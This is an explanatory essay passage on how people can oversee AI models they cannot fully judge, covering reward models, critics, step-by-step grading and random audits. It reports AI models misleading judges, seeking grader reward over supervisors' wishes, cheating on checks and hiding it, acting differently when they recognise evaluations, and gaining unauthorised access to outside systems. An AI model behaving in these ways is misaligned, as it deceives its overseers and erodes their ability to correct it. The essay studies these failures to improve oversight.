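Feedback on the policy's latest behaviour helps only if the judge can see what is wrong with that behaviour. It corrected the reward models for Pong and the spacecraft because anyone can see a lost point or a crash. But if judges are wrong about 58.5% of the trained model's answers, as in this experiment, new judgments from them would teach the reward model to repeat their mistakes.

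Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically by training a detector on the model's internal activity. An earlier detector of this type worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs did hardly better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. A firm that tests its checks only on mistakes it has planted may therefore overestimate how well they work.

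### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable model may instead work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) is likely to reward, and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

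The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two possibilities like this:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
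4. They compared how often the copies broke the promise. A large difference in the grader's favour meant that the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a single run of reinforcement learning. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 programming evaluations that tested harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

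OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training doesn't always have this effect.

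Researchers are now trying to predict which habits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $s$ is 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest, and $w$ is the weight that training gives each output, a simple version of the equation is

$$\text{change in the trait's share}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\text{average }w}$$

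Suppose half of the model's summaries end on a confident note, and 60% of these pass, compared with 40% of the others. If training weights each summary by whether it passed, the covariance between weight and confident endings is 0.05. Dividing this by the average weight of 0.5 gives an increase of 0.1, so confident endings spread from 50% of summaries to 60% in one round. This would happen even if the confident ending caused none of the passes. The model may just tend to sound confident when it has understood the report. In the paper's simulations, traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and less common when they correlated negatively.

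*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Looking for cracked bearings earns reward only in bridge reports, but working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. This is a difficulty for trainers, who usually add variety when a model has learned something too narrow.

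The newest models may be improving in this respect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a December 2026 benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat to pass a check. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other developers' models had rates above 10%. But if an agent has 100 independent chances to cheat, a 0.8% rate gives a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and a 4.1% rate gives a 98% chance.

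A low cheating rate can also be misleading. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A benchmark counts only the cheating it can detect, so a low rate could mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), adds that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

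### Should a good record earn less checking?

Suppose the editor has checked 1,000 summaries thoroughly and found no serious omissions. If she would have caught any that were there, and future reports resemble past ones, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of summaries omit something serious. She would learn little more by checking another thousand, and could spend the time inspecting a bridge instead. People often make this kind of judgment, as experienced users of Claude Code did when they turned on automatic approval.

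A reviewer's corrections can also do harm once the learner is better than she is. Suppose 95% of the learner's statements are right, and she judges statements correctly 80% of the time. In 100 statements, she will object to 4 of the 5 wrong ones and 19 of the 95 right ones. If she rewrites everything she objects to, she will spoil far more statements than she repairs. This may be the best argument for correcting a strong learner less, and it gets stronger as the learner improves.

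Developers also reason from a model's record. In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a strong tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It cites its experience with earlier models, along with its training methods and its tests of the models' behaviour. The report also describes monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes, which are meant to limit the damage if Anthropic is wrong.

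Opponents reply that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the summariser is careful only when it can tell someone will check. If it behaves perfectly in 1,000 checks it recognised as checks, the chance is still 10%, because a reliable summariser would have behaved the same way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found its models do sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from such tests.

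When a firm installs a new version of its summariser, the old version's track record may also not apply, because the new version is a different model. A teacher doesn't have this problem with a pupil she came to trust last year, who is still the same person. Anthropic's report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Good behaviour is evidence about a model when the reliable and untrustworthy kinds would behave differently, so the opponents' argument goes too far if it means that good behaviour never counts. Suppose the firm can check summaries in a way the model can't anticipate. An untrustworthy model would leave out something important in 5% of them, and a reliable one in 1%. If 100 checks find no such omissions, the chance that the model is untrustworthy falls from 10% to about 0.2%. Højmark and colleagues' method similarly creates a situation in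 which the two kinds of model should act differently.

The evaluation organisation METR had to decide how much confidence such evidence warrants when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the claim was true, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

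The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR states that nobody removed anything and that its conclusions did not change. The review's reasoning is still directly relevant to fading. If people trust a model mainly because it can't yet do much damage, that reason weakens as the model improves, unlike a tutor's confidence, which grows with her pupil's skill.

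The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different failures. A long clean record is a good reason for the editor to stop looking for mistakes she reliably catches on familiar kinds of report. It is weak evidence about mistakes she can't see, or about what the model does when it can tell that nobody will check. For those, she needs a different kind of check, even if she spends less time checking overall.

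### Giving the judge an AI critic

One proposal is to have a second model, called a critic, look for faults. The critic might point out that page 212 of the inquiry describes a cracked bearing that the summary leaves out. The editor can then check the claim by reading one page instead of 300, without having to trust the critic.

Wen and colleagues list critiques and debates between models among the ways to help judges. In the debate experiment they cite, by Khan and colleagues (2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a passage that only the models could read. People who heard the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without it. Wen and colleagues used questions from the same collection. The main difference is that their judges heard one model defend one answer, with no opponent to point out its flaws.

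Critics can also find faults in programs. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment by McAleese and colleagues, reviewers preferred a model's critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer such false reports than it did alone. The editor could waste her morning checking false reports.

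Wen and colleagues warn that researchers have rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here. A critic that learned from the same data as the summariser may miss the same things, just as reward models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts. The experts then face the original difficulty of judging work reliably, but on a smaller scale, because they need to examine only a sample of the critic's work and can take their time.

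### Judging the steps as well as the result

People can also judge how the model reached its answer. The summariser could first list every page that mentions damage, then rank the defects, then write its summary. If the bearing is missing from the summary, the editor can see whether the model left page 212 off its list or ranked the bearing too low. The two mistakes need different corrections, and a mark for the finished summary would not distinguish them.

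The best-known test of this idea used mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) trained one reward model on people's judgments of individual steps and another on whether the final answer was correct. Each model then picked the solution it scored highest out of 1,860 for each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. This is a useful gain, but it may not carry over to summaries of defects, because reasonable engineers may disagree about which defects to include, whereas a step in a proof is right or wrong whoever reads it.

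Written steps also show how a model works only if they reflect what determines its output. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it, and that its reasoning often doesn't correspond closely to its final action. If trainers reward steps that look sensible, the model may learn only to make its steps look sensible, just as rewards for convincing arguments produced convincing arguments. Judging steps is safest when the editor can check each one against something outside the model, such as a cited page.

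### What random audits can and can't find

In a random audit, the editor picks a few summaries by chance and examines them thoroughly, reading the whole inquiry if necessary. If a share $b$ of summaries have a serious omission and she catches each omission she meets with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ audits reveal at least one is

$$1-(1-bd)^n$$

If 1% of summaries contain omissions, an auditor who catches every omission has a 39% chance of finding at least one by checking 50 summaries and a 95% chance by checking 300. If she misses half of the omissions, her chance with 300 summaries is 78%.

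This formula depends on the number of audits, not the share of the work they cover. If the firm's output grows from 3,000 summaries a year to 30,000, 300 audits will measure the rate of omissions about as well as before, although the audited share has dropped from 10% to 1%. The share of work that is checked can therefore reasonably fall as a system grows, even if the firm doesn't trust the model. But if the rate stays the same, ten times as many omissions will reach clients, so the firm may want a lower rate before it expands.

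In 60 hours, the editor could skim 360 summaries for ten minutes each or thoroughly audit 10 for six hours each. If 5% have a serious omission and skimming catches a fifth of them, skimming will find three or four omissions, while the audits will probably find one at most. Skimming is therefore the better way to find ordinary mistakes. But if training has left mainly omissions that nobody notices in ten minutes, skimming may never find them, and she can learn what it misses only by doing a few thorough audits.

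Random audits are nearly useless for finding very rare events, and Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how rare such events can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for relevant records, which led to three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The first search missed this set, and Anthropic discovered it only while preparing material for METR.

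Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four, so for events this rare, searching every transcript automatically is far more useful than reading a few carefully.

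Finding all four known cases again is a reasonable but not strict test of the search, because a method that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic found the fourth case because someone had to assemble the records for an outside organisation, which is a good reason to have other people check the work too.

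The firm also has to decide whether to train the summariser on its audit findings. These are the most accurate judgments it has, so leaving them out of training is wasteful. But if the firm trains on all of them, it will gradually remove the mistakes its audits catch and leave the ones they miss, as it did with the editor's ordinary judgments. It could train on some of the audits and reserve the rest for measuring how often the summaries are wrong. Preferably, a different auditor would do the reserved audits, using different methods.
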